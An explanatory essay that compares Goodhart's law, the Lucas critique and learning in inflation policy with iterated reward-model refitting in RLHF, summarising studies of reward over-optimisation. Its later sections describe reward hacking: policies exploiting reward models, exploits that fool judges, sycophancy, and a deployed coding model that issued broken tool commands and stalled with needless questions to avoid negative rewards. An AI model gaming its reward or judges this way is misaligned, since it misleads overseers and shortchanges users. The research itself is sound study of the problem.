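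At the end of 1973 the Bank of England began to penalise banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, and the banks arranged loans that stayed off their balance sheets. When the penalties ended in June 1980, these loans returned to the balance sheets. Sterling M3, a measure of cash and bank deposits, rose by about 5% in one month.

The Thatcher government had just put sterling M3 at the centre of its plan to reduce inflation. The target for 1980–81 was growth of 7–11%, but sterling M3 grew by about 19%. In 1985–86 the target was 5–9% and growth was about 17%. Yet retail price inflation fell from 18% in 1980 to below 5% in 1983, so anyone who had forecast inflation from money growth would have been badly wrong. From 1987 the government set no target for sterling M3.

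The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also began focusing on money growth in 1979. The ratio of national spending to M1, a narrow measure of money, had risen by about 3% a year for three decades. The ratio fell in 1982, and the Fed soon gave M1 much less weight.

Only part of this is clear evidence for Goodhart's law. British banks did move business to escape the penalties. But Britain also abolished its controls on moving money abroad in 1979, and American banks had begun to pay interest on checking accounts. Either change could have upset the old relationships even if no target had been set.

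Authorities may overlook manipulation of their own targets because they want to show that they have met them, according to *goodharts law* (2018), a blog repost of a first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's own. The account attributes the law's popularity partly to its being simpler than the Lucas critique.

### The Lucas critique

In the early 1970s economists evaluated policies by estimating equations for how households and firms behaved, then calculating which policy gave the best result if those equations didn't change. Robert Lucas objected in 1976 that people base their behaviour on the policy they expect, so changing the policy changes the equations. He accepted that the models forecast well, but accurate forecasts under one policy are no evidence that a model would be accurate under another.

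One of his three examples was the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In a simple version, the unemployment rate is 5 minus surprise inflation, the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expected. Suppose the central bank aims for 2% inflation, people expect 2%, and small accidents push the actual rate slightly above or below. The data then lie on the line

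unemployment = 7 − inflation.

A government that treats this line as a fixed trade-off might choose 5% inflation to get 2% unemployment. This works only until people expect 5% inflation. Unemployment then returns to 5%, and new data lie on the line unemployment = 10 − inflation.

American policy in the 1960s followed a similar course, according to the QuantEcon lecture *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation*. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow found a Phillips curve in US data and presented it as a menu of options for policymakers, though they also warned that the curve might change shape. Inflation rose over the following years, but average unemployment did not fall.

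Perdomo regards the Lucas critique as an example of the problem studied in performative prediction. In the terms of that field, Lucas's opponents chose a policy θ as if the distribution map D(θ) were constant.

### A loop that converges to needless inflation

A government that refits the Phillips curve every year will notice that the line has moved, but this need not help. Suppose it wants to minimise the sum of squared unemployment and squared inflation. If people expect inflation of x, the latest data lie on the line 5 + x − inflation, and the government's best choice is

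inflation = (5 + x)/2.

If people expect whatever inflation was last year, starting from zero, the sequence is:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation | 0 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 4.375 | 5 |
| Actual inflation | 2.5 | 3.75 | 4.375 | 4.688 | 5 |
| Unemployment | 2.5 | 3.75 | 4.375 | 4.688 | 5 |
| Loss | 12.5 | 28.1 | 38.3 | 43.9 | 50 |

Each round halves the gap between inflation and 5%, as in the contraction theorem for mild responses. At 5% inflation, the government has no reason to change its policy. But if it could commit to zero inflation and people believed it, unemployment would still be 5% and the loss would be only 25. The refitting government's loss is lower than this in the first year and higher in every later year.

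Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in 1977. In this problem, economists call 5% inflation the Nash outcome and zero inflation the Ramsey outcome. In the terminology of performative prediction, the Nash outcome is stable and the Ramsey outcome is optimal.

QuantEcon's *The Credibility Problem* proves that the loop converges however strong the trade-off is. If each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by s points, every round multiplies the gap between inflation and its final level by s²/(1 + s²), which is always below 1. Inflation settles at 5s and the loss at 25(1 + s²), so a larger s slows convergence and raises the final loss. At s = 2 the loss is 125, five times the loss under a commitment to zero inflation.

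The government cannot reach the better outcome of zero inflation just by promising it, because once people expect zero inflation, the government gains by choosing 2.5%. In a repeated game, concern for its reputation might restrain it, but the theory then allows outcomes ranging from permanent zero inflation to paths worse than permanent 5% inflation.

### When least-squares learning converges

Rational expectations would be a more convincing assumption if people came to form them through ordinary learning. If people expect the average of all past inflation rates instead of last year's rate, and the government still chooses its best reply, expectations again approach 5%, but slowly. Starting from zero, they come within half a percentage point of that rate after 32 years, compared with four years when people expect last year's rate.

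Averaging also converges in more cases than plain refitting, as the one-number population with b = −1.5 showed. Plain refitting converges only if b, the change in the outcome when expectations rise by one unit, is between −1 and 1, but averaging converges for any b below 1.

Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent extended this analysis in 1989 to learners who estimate many coefficients by least squares. QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics* describes their approach. Let T(φ) be the coefficients that best fit the data when everyone acts on the coefficients φ. Because each new observation changes a long-run estimate only slightly, the estimates eventually follow the smooth path

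dφ/dt = T(φ) − φ.

A rational expectations equilibrium is a point where T(φ) = φ. Economists call the equilibrium *E-stable* if the path returns to it after a small disturbance, and under suitable conditions least-squares learners converge to such an equilibrium. With a single coefficient, E-stability requires the slope of T to be below 1. The 2001 book by George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja is the standard account of this theory.

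The result depends on how learners weight their data. In *Impacts of Priors on Convergence and Escapes from Nash Inflation*, Sargent and Williams found that some prior beliefs about how coefficients drift prevent convergence even to an E-stable equilibrium.

### Self-confirming beliefs and escapes from them

The government may also be wrong about how the economy works and never find out. Suppose it ignores people's expectations and regresses unemployment on inflation. When it aims for 5% inflation, small control errors move inflation above and below 5%, and the best-fitting line is unemployment = 10 − inflation, with both in percent. Given this line, 5% inflation is the best choice, and choosing it produces data that fit the line. Economists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*. The line predicts 10% unemployment at zero inflation. Unemployment would actually be 5% once people expected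 zero inflation, but the government never tries it.

A government that weights all past data equally stays near this equilibrium. In simulations for his 1999 book *The Conquest of American Inflation*, Sargent gave recent data more weight, so an observation lost half its influence after about 27 periods. Inflation then repeatedly dropped from about 5% to near zero without any large shock or change of procedure.

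*Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) explains these escapes mathematically. An escape begins when, by chance, inflation and unemployment are both higher than expected in some periods and both lower in others. The trade-off then looks weaker than it is, so the government lowers inflation. The public anticipates the cut, so unemployment does not rise. These new data flatten the fitted line further, which leads to more cuts. In a worked example in QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation*, the line's slope goes from −1 to −0.02 and inflation falls from 5% to 0.1%.

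The escape is temporary. By its end, the government has learned what Cho and colleagues call "too strong a version of the natural rate hypothesis", because it sees no trade-off between inflation and unemployment, even for surprise inflation. While inflation stays near zero, it varies only through control errors, which do affect unemployment, so the estimated slope gradually returns to −1 and inflation rises again. In earlier simulations by Christopher Sims and Heetaik Chung, the government escaped once and then stayed near zero inflation, apparently for good. Sargent and Williams traced the difference to the government's assumptions about how the coefficients drift.

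In this model, old data therefore stabilize the loop around the worse outcome. The government leaves that outcome only because it discounts those data as they age.

### What ended high inflation

US consumer price inflation reached almost 15% in early 1980 and fell below 4% by the end of 1982, under Fed chairman Paul Volcker. Sargent and Söderström (2000), in *The conquest of American inflation*, compare two explanations. In the first, policymakers learned from economists such as Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment is temporary, and stopped trying to exploit it. In the second, they kept re-estimating the Phillips curve in the way Lucas had criticised, until the estimated trade-off had worsened so much that lower inflation was the best policy under their own model.

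The timing counts against the first account, since Friedman and Phelps had published their theory by 1968 but high inflation lasted for more than another decade. Some statistical evidence supports the second account. *Why Inflation Rose and Fell* estimates a model in which policymakers underestimate both the natural rate of unemployment and the persistence of inflation, and finds that it accounts well for the path of US inflation and unemployment. *Escaping Nash and Volatile Inflation*, a Bank of England paper, suggests that Britain and other countries may also have escaped a high-inflation equilibrium. But models of beliefs can be adjusted in many ways to fit a single rise and fall in inflation, and Sargent's model deliberately leaves out the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979.

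Formal commitments came too late to explain the fall in inflation. The Fed announced a numerical target only in 2012. US unemployment also rose during the disinflation, reaching 10.8% in late 1982, whereas in the simple model a commitment that everyone believes lowers inflation without raising unemployment. People therefore probably doubted the new policy or were slow to learn about it.

Institutions may better explain why inflation stayed low. British inflation had fallen below 5% by 1983 but was back up to 9.5% in 1990. The government adopted an inflation target in 1992 and gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997. From 1993 to 2006, annual inflation stayed between about 1.5% and 3.5%. The United States also had low inflation over those years without a formal target, so the target cannot be the whole explanation.

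The inflation of the 2020s tested these arrangements. US inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022 and was 3.7% in September 2026. According to Reis (2026), prices rose 10 percentage points more between early 2021 and the end of 2024 than the Fed's target implied. QuantEcon's history says the quick fall from the peak may support the view that commitment works, since long-run expectations held steady. But Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2025), in *Inflation, Expectations and Monetary Policy*, argue that most people's expectations "have been and remain unanchored". If they are right, low inflation before 2021 owed less to public confidence in the target than central bankers believed.

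### How much the Lucas critique matters in practice

The Phillips curve has been unstable. QuantEcon estimates that inflation changed by +0.43 with each extra point of unemployment in 1960–1983, by +0.13 in 1984–2007 and by −0.40 since 2008. Expectations could cause such shifts, but so could oil prices, a pandemic or changes in the labour market.

Other estimated relationships changed less than Lucas's argument might suggest. Glenn Rudebusch, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, argued in 2005 that past shifts in US monetary policy were too small to alter standard forecasting equations noticeably, even if people look ahead. In the simple Phillips curve, for example, raising expected inflation from 2% to 2.5% moves the line by half a point, which ordinary noise could hide, while raising it to 10% moves the line by eight points. The critique therefore matters most for policies very different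 from those in the data.

The Fed's slow reaction to inflation in 2021 may be a recent example. QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* follows a 2025 paper by Sargent and Noah Williams in simulating a Fed that regularly re-estimates how long inflation shocks last and how strongly inflation responds to the state of the economy. By 2019, its estimates implied that shocks faded quickly and that reducing inflation would require a large economic slowdown. The simulated Fed's recommended interest rate barely moved in 2021. With its estimates from 2000, it would have recommended a rate above 4% before the real Fed acted.

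The recommended rate had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate between 1991 and 2025. This is weaker support than it appears, because the simulation penalises large changes from the rate the real Fed set a quarter earlier. The comparison with the beliefs of 2000 is more informative, since both versions include the same penalty.

Sargent and Williams suggest that the Fed's success produced these beliefs. When a central bank reacts strongly to every rise in inflation, the rises are short-lived, so a regression shows little persistence. In their theoretical model, the share of a rise that remains one period later falls from nearly all to about half as policy becomes more aggressive. The estimate is correct while the bank keeps reacting strongly, but if the bank uses it to justify waiting, inflation becomes more persistent. The Kansas City Fed also describes this risk. However, the surge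 had other possible causes, including government spending and disrupted supply, so the episode does not establish that refitted beliefs caused the delay.

### Where the comparison with AI training fails

The public in these models wants to forecast inflation correctly and gains nothing from the government's mistakes as such, whereas a policy trained against a reward model scores higher by finding outputs that the reward model overrates. The loop in the inflation game converges for any strength of trade-off, but a trained policy can respond far more sharply than the public does. If the KL penalty weight τ is small, a tiny change in scores can make the policy switch almost completely to different outputs.

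The measurements also differ, because households cannot lower measured unemployment by persuading statisticians, whereas a language model's output can influence the person who judges it. British banks that moved loans off their books are a closer parallel, because they changed the measured value without changing what it was meant to track.

Economists still disagree about what ended the high inflation of the 1970s, partly because nobody can rerun the decade with a different monetary policy. Developers can repeat a training run with a different reward model, so they can measure the trained policy's response directly with the test described earlier.

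Commitment, however, is less useful to them. A believable promise of zero inflation works because people base their current decisions on the inflation they expect. A policy trained only on its current reward has no such expectations, so a promise about future reward models would not change what it does.

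## Evidence from retraining reward models

Developers who retrain a reward model run the refitting loop deliberately. The policy is the responder, and the reward model is stable if retraining it on the outputs of the policy optimized against it leaves it unchanged.

Experiments on retraining reward models have to measure how good the policy's outputs are, as well as how accurately the reward model predicts people's judgements. The predictions could be accurate even if the outputs were bad, because a policy that gave everyone the same bad answer would make those judgements easy to predict.

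Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi set out this correspondence in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* and note that geometric convergence is not assured, since the policy may respond too sharply. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the loop works in practice.

### Over-optimization against a fixed reward model

In over-optimization, the policy's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure peaks and then falls. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized policy does get better at earning a high score, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality. Lambert regards the problem as unavoidable when the reward is a learned model.

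Gao and colleagues devised the experiment that most later work copies. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of humans to label the training data for a proxy reward model. This let them track both the proxy score and the true reward, as given by the gold-standard model, during optimization. The pattern in which the true reward rose and fell depended on the optimization method and changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. They never refitted the proxy, so their results describe only the first round of the loop.

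### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues added three more rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one in place of human labellers. The researchers then trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds and one with four.

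Retraining the reward model reduced over-optimization. In the first round, the true reward dropped below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that divergence, provided the policy restarted from its original version each time. The gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's also narrowed with each round. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained in every version.

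Pooling the judgements from all rounds worked best, probably mostly because it provided more data. By the fourth round the pooled dataset was four times as large as a single batch. A sample drawn from all rounds but limited to the size of one batch did only slightly better than the latest batch alone. The theory of averaging also favours refitting on all past data, but the larger dataset is a simpler explanation for this result.

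Combining the reward models was less effective than pooling the data. With the smaller models, averaging the scores of all reward models trained so far did about as well as using only the newest one. With the larger models, both averaging the scores and taking the lowest score came close to the pooled-data result by the fourth round.

Policies that continued training from the previous round often failed to recover. They over-optimized again in the second round, and their average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Long optimization had also made their outputs less varied. Starting each round from a blend of the old and new policies gave steady improvement, but it did not fix the runs that had over-optimized most. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable method. It also matches the basic theory's assumption that the responder has no memory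 of earlier rounds.

The levelling off after three rounds is consistent with convergence but does not establish it. The study measured each reward model's distance from the judge, not from the previous reward model. Pooling also makes each new batch a smaller share of the data, so later reward models tend to change less even if the policy responds as strongly as before.

The experiment defined the true reward as the judge's own score, so the labels could not be wrong either. The experiment shows that a reward model can catch up with a judge that the policy cannot mislead.

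### How outputs steer the next reward model

Gauthier and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that ordinary training does not account for the policy's effect on the next reward model, which is trained on the policy's outputs.

Write ψ for the policy's parameters, and θ*(ψ) for the reward model that results from refitting on the policy's outputs. Let J(ψ, θ) be the policy's average score under θ minus the KL penalty. Now suppose that the policy's objective counts the scores from the reward model that its own outputs will produce. A small change in ψ then matters in two ways:

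dJ/dψ = ∂J/∂ψ + (∂J/∂θ)(dθ*/dψ).

Ordinary training follows the first term alone, because it treats the reward model as fixed. The second is the *steering term*.

To work it out, imagine giving one output y slightly more weight in the reward model's training data. At the refitted parameters the average gradient of the loss is zero. The extra weight adds the gradient of the loss on y, ∇ℓ(y), so the parameters shift until the total is zero again. Per unit of added weight, they move by

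I(y) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(y),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Statisticians call this the *influence function*. Let g be the direction of parameter change that raises the policy's average score fastest. Including the steering term is then the same as training the policy on an effective reward of

r(y) + g · I(y).

An output earns a bonus if training on it would move the reward model in a direction that raises the policy's scores.

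With half the squared error as the loss, ∇ℓ(y) is (r(y) − u(y))∇r(y), where u(y) is the label. Inverting H is impractical for a large network, so Gauthier and colleagues leave it out and consider only how training on y would change the score of y itself. The bonus becomes

−(r(y) − u(y)) ‖∇r(y)‖²,

times a strength that the developer sets. It is negative for outputs that the reward model overrates and positive for those it underrates. They call training with such a term *foresighted policy optimization*. The foresight comes from the developer, who adds the term to the objective, so the policy need not do any planning of its own.

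### A stable reward model that points the wrong way

Gauthier and colleagues prove in a simple case that, without this term, correct labels can fail to repair the reward model. An output y is a list of numbers, and the reward model scores it as θ · y. The policy produces the output that maximises θ · y − (c/2)‖y‖², where the second part stands in for the KL penalty. That output is y = θ/c, which points in the same direction as θ.

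The reward model then takes a gradient step to reduce its squared error on that output. The gradient of θ · y with respect to θ is y, which is parallel to θ, so each update changes the length of θ but not its direction. Retraining therefore never corrects an error in the initial reward model's direction.

For example, let c be 0.2 and let the true value of an output be 10 exp(−0.3d²), where d is its distance from the ideal output. Suppose the ideal lies 3 units along the reward model's initial direction and 1 unit to the side. The best output in that direction is 3 units out and has a value of 7.4. With small steps and no other penalty on θ, the loop goes past it and stops 4.45 units out, where the value is 3.95. The reward model also scores this output at 3.95, so refitting leaves the model unchanged. Every label the model received was accurate, yet the final output is little more than half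 as good as one the policy had already passed. The government that never tried zero inflation was in a similar position.

The failure depends on two conditions: the policy produces a single output per round, and the reward model learns only from the latest one. Gauthier and colleagues relaxed both conditions in a ten-dimensional simulation. The policy varied its outputs slightly, and the reward model, a neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent outputs. Over 4,000 rounds, the ordinary loop first approached the ideal output and then drifted away, while the foresighted version reached it.

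That comparison favors foresight, because the correction used the true value u(y) of every output while the policy was training, and the ordinary policy did not have that information. Changes to the reward model also largely removed the problem without foresight. Widening the layers from 32 to 256 units nearly eliminated the failure, so a large part of the cause seems to be that the reward model was too small to represent what people value. Keeping the entire history of outputs let the ordinary loop approach the ideal even with the small network, although enlarging the memory from 1 output to 500 did not reliably help.

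The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all the data and restarting the policy each round. In the simulation, the policy continued from the previous round and the reward model retained almost nothing from earlier rounds. Making the reward model retain what it had learned was enough to bring the ordinary loop close to the ideal.

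Gauthier and colleagues also used the simulation to test the derivation's assumption of strong convexity. They checked the curvature at 81 points during training and found a direction of downward curvature at every one, so the assumption did not hold. At most of these points, the simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full formula.

### A test on a small language model

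Gauthier and colleagues then tried their method on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. For each of 500 prompts, the policy generated eight short answers and was trained on one of them. Ordinary retraining picked the answer with the highest score, and the foresighted versions added the correction before picking. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B supplied the preference labels for the reward model.

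One foresighted version also used these "oracle" labels to compute the correction for all eight answers. The other estimated the correction by comparing two successive reward models. If the latest update lowered an answer's score relative to a reference answer, the reward model had probably been overrating it. This estimate got the direction of the reward model's error right about 93% of the time.

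A separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Foresighted version against ordinary retraining | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction from oracle labels | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction from successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

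The larger margin has limited practical relevance, because a developer with reliable labels for all eight answers could train on the best one and would hardly need a reward model. The smaller margin comes from the version a developer could use, but it is weak evidence. The win rate is 52.5% if ties count as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Each method also had only one training run, so the test cannot separate the effect of foresight from luck in training.

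The oracle is also a problem because it rated answers by how probable the frozen Llama model found the text, which measures how typical the wording is rather than whether the answer is true. The gain on TruthfulQA may therefore have little to do with a better fit to the labels. Some of it may reflect caution, since the judge was instructed to penalize confident errors. In several published examples, the oracle-corrected policy declined to answer, even when asked to complete the name of the United Arab Emirates, which the ordinary policy got right.

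The comparisons also do not include the model as it was before training, so they cannot show that ordinary retraining made the policy worse, which the theory of a self-reinforcing loop predicts.

### Foresight when labels can be corrupted

The correction depends on the label u(y), not on the output's true quality. If the developer sets the correction's strength so that the multiplier on r(y) − u(y) is 1, the effective reward is r(y) − (r(y) − u(y)) = u(y). The policy then trains on the label its output is about to receive.

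Suppose a reward model scores an honest answer at 0.55, which is correct, and an exploit at 0.70. With a penalty weight τ of 0.1 and a reference policy that produces both equally often, ordinary training leads to the exploit 82% of the time. What foresight does to this figure depends on the judges:

| | Label for the exploit | Policy's share of exploits |
|---|---|---|
| No foresight | – | 82% |
| Foresight, judges recognise the exploit | 0.20 | 3% |
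| Foresight, the exploit fools the judges | 0.90 | 97% |

Foresight discourages exploits before the reward model has been trained on them if the labels are accurate, but it rewards the policy for corrupting the labels if they can be corrupted. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge something close to this when they describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can cause its reward model to overrate it.

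The simplified correction mostly brings forward what the next refit would do anyway. The full steering term is more worrying, because g covers everything the policy produces. A low-scoring answer could still be worth giving if the judgement it receives raises the scores of many other answers. A developer who added the full term would be training the policy to do what a policy that planned across refits might do without that term.

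The version that needs no oracle is also vulnerable to this problem. It treats a rise in an answer's score as a sign that the reward model had underrated the answer, but the score also rises when the answer has fooled the judges. The Llama experiment could not have shown this because its oracle was correct by definition.

### Retraining larger models

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested refitting at Google DeepMind with policies and reward models of about 9 billion parameters. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated up to 200,000 human choices between pairs of answers. One method fitted the reward model once, to choices between answers from the original policy. Another collected choices in batches of 25,600, and after each batch it refitted the reward model to all choices so far and retrained the policy from its original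 version. The second method did much better than the first. It pooled data and restarted the policy, the same combination that worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

Updating both models after every batch of 64 choices did better still, but only once Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to every training signal. Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed, and the constant prevented this. Lowering the learning rate only postponed the collapse, which suggests that overly large updates were not the cause. Their most efficient method also collected judgements where the reward model was most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the fit-once method trained on 200,000.

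The same simulator supplied the choices and determined which policy had won. Like the smaller experiment, this one measures how quickly a policy learns to produce outputs that a judge prefers, so an exploit of that judge would count as an improvement.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences, and evaluated it on benchmarks separate from the reward model. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the policy's rating on a benchmark of mental-health conversations peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. The policy had picked up habits that the reward model scored highly, such as beginning about 60% of its replies with "Okay", which it had almost never done before. In a parallel experiment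 on creative writing, nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

They then retrained the counselling reward model to penalize these habits, adding about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000. Each new pair contrasted a reply that had none of the known exploits with one that had at least one. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were different from the earlier ones. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so accuracy on such data did not show how easily a policy could exploit either.

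This is the clearest evidence that one refit can replace old exploits with new ones, as the "nearest unblocked strategy" argument predicts. It does not fully test the loop, because Baldo and colleagues refitted only once and the new pairs did not come from psychologists. A language model had identified the bad habits, and the old reward model helped to choose the good replies, so some of the old reward model's errors may have carried over. Wolf and colleagues also found over-optimization after one refit, but it diminished over later rounds.

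Correcting the reward more often worked better. Every five training steps, a language model read 32 of the policy's outputs and could write a new penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seemed to favour. With these corrections, the rating peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition that the designer must revise the objective quickly relative to the machine's changes. However, by far the largest gain was on the part of the benchmark that marks down repetitive and formulaic replies, which many of the penalties also target. The method can also correct only the exploits that the language model recognises in the outputs.

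*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes how researchers increasingly update the reward model and the policy together. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) considers this an effective answer to outdated reward models, but warns that the pair may settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. In this theory's terms, that would be a stable reward model with bad labels.

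### What developers report from deployed systems

Companies have published a few accounts of correcting faulty rewards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the fault to a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality that happened to favour metaphors about goblins and other creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

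In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often again even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Correcting a reward does not immediately correct the loop, because models already in training may have learned from outputs that the old reward encouraged. Correction can also depend a lot on luck, since a slight tendency to overstate confidence would be harder to notice and search for than goblins.

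Cursor, which makes a coding tool, retrains its Composer model on the reactions of real users and can release a new version about every five hours. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* explains that the short cycle keeps the training data close to what the current model produces, which reduces the risk of over-optimization. In tests on live users, the model's edits survived in the codebase 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These measures are probably close to the rewards, so the improvements are better evidence that the optimization worked than that users were better off.

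daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which summarises the company's account, reports that the model also learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken commands to its tools and by asking unnecessary questions to put off edits. A user cannot reject an edit that the model never made, so that edit gets no label, just as a bank cannot learn whether a loan it never granted would have been repaid. Retraining every five hours would not by itself reveal the missing labels. The developer has to notice that they are missing and decide how much to penalise the model for not making an edit.
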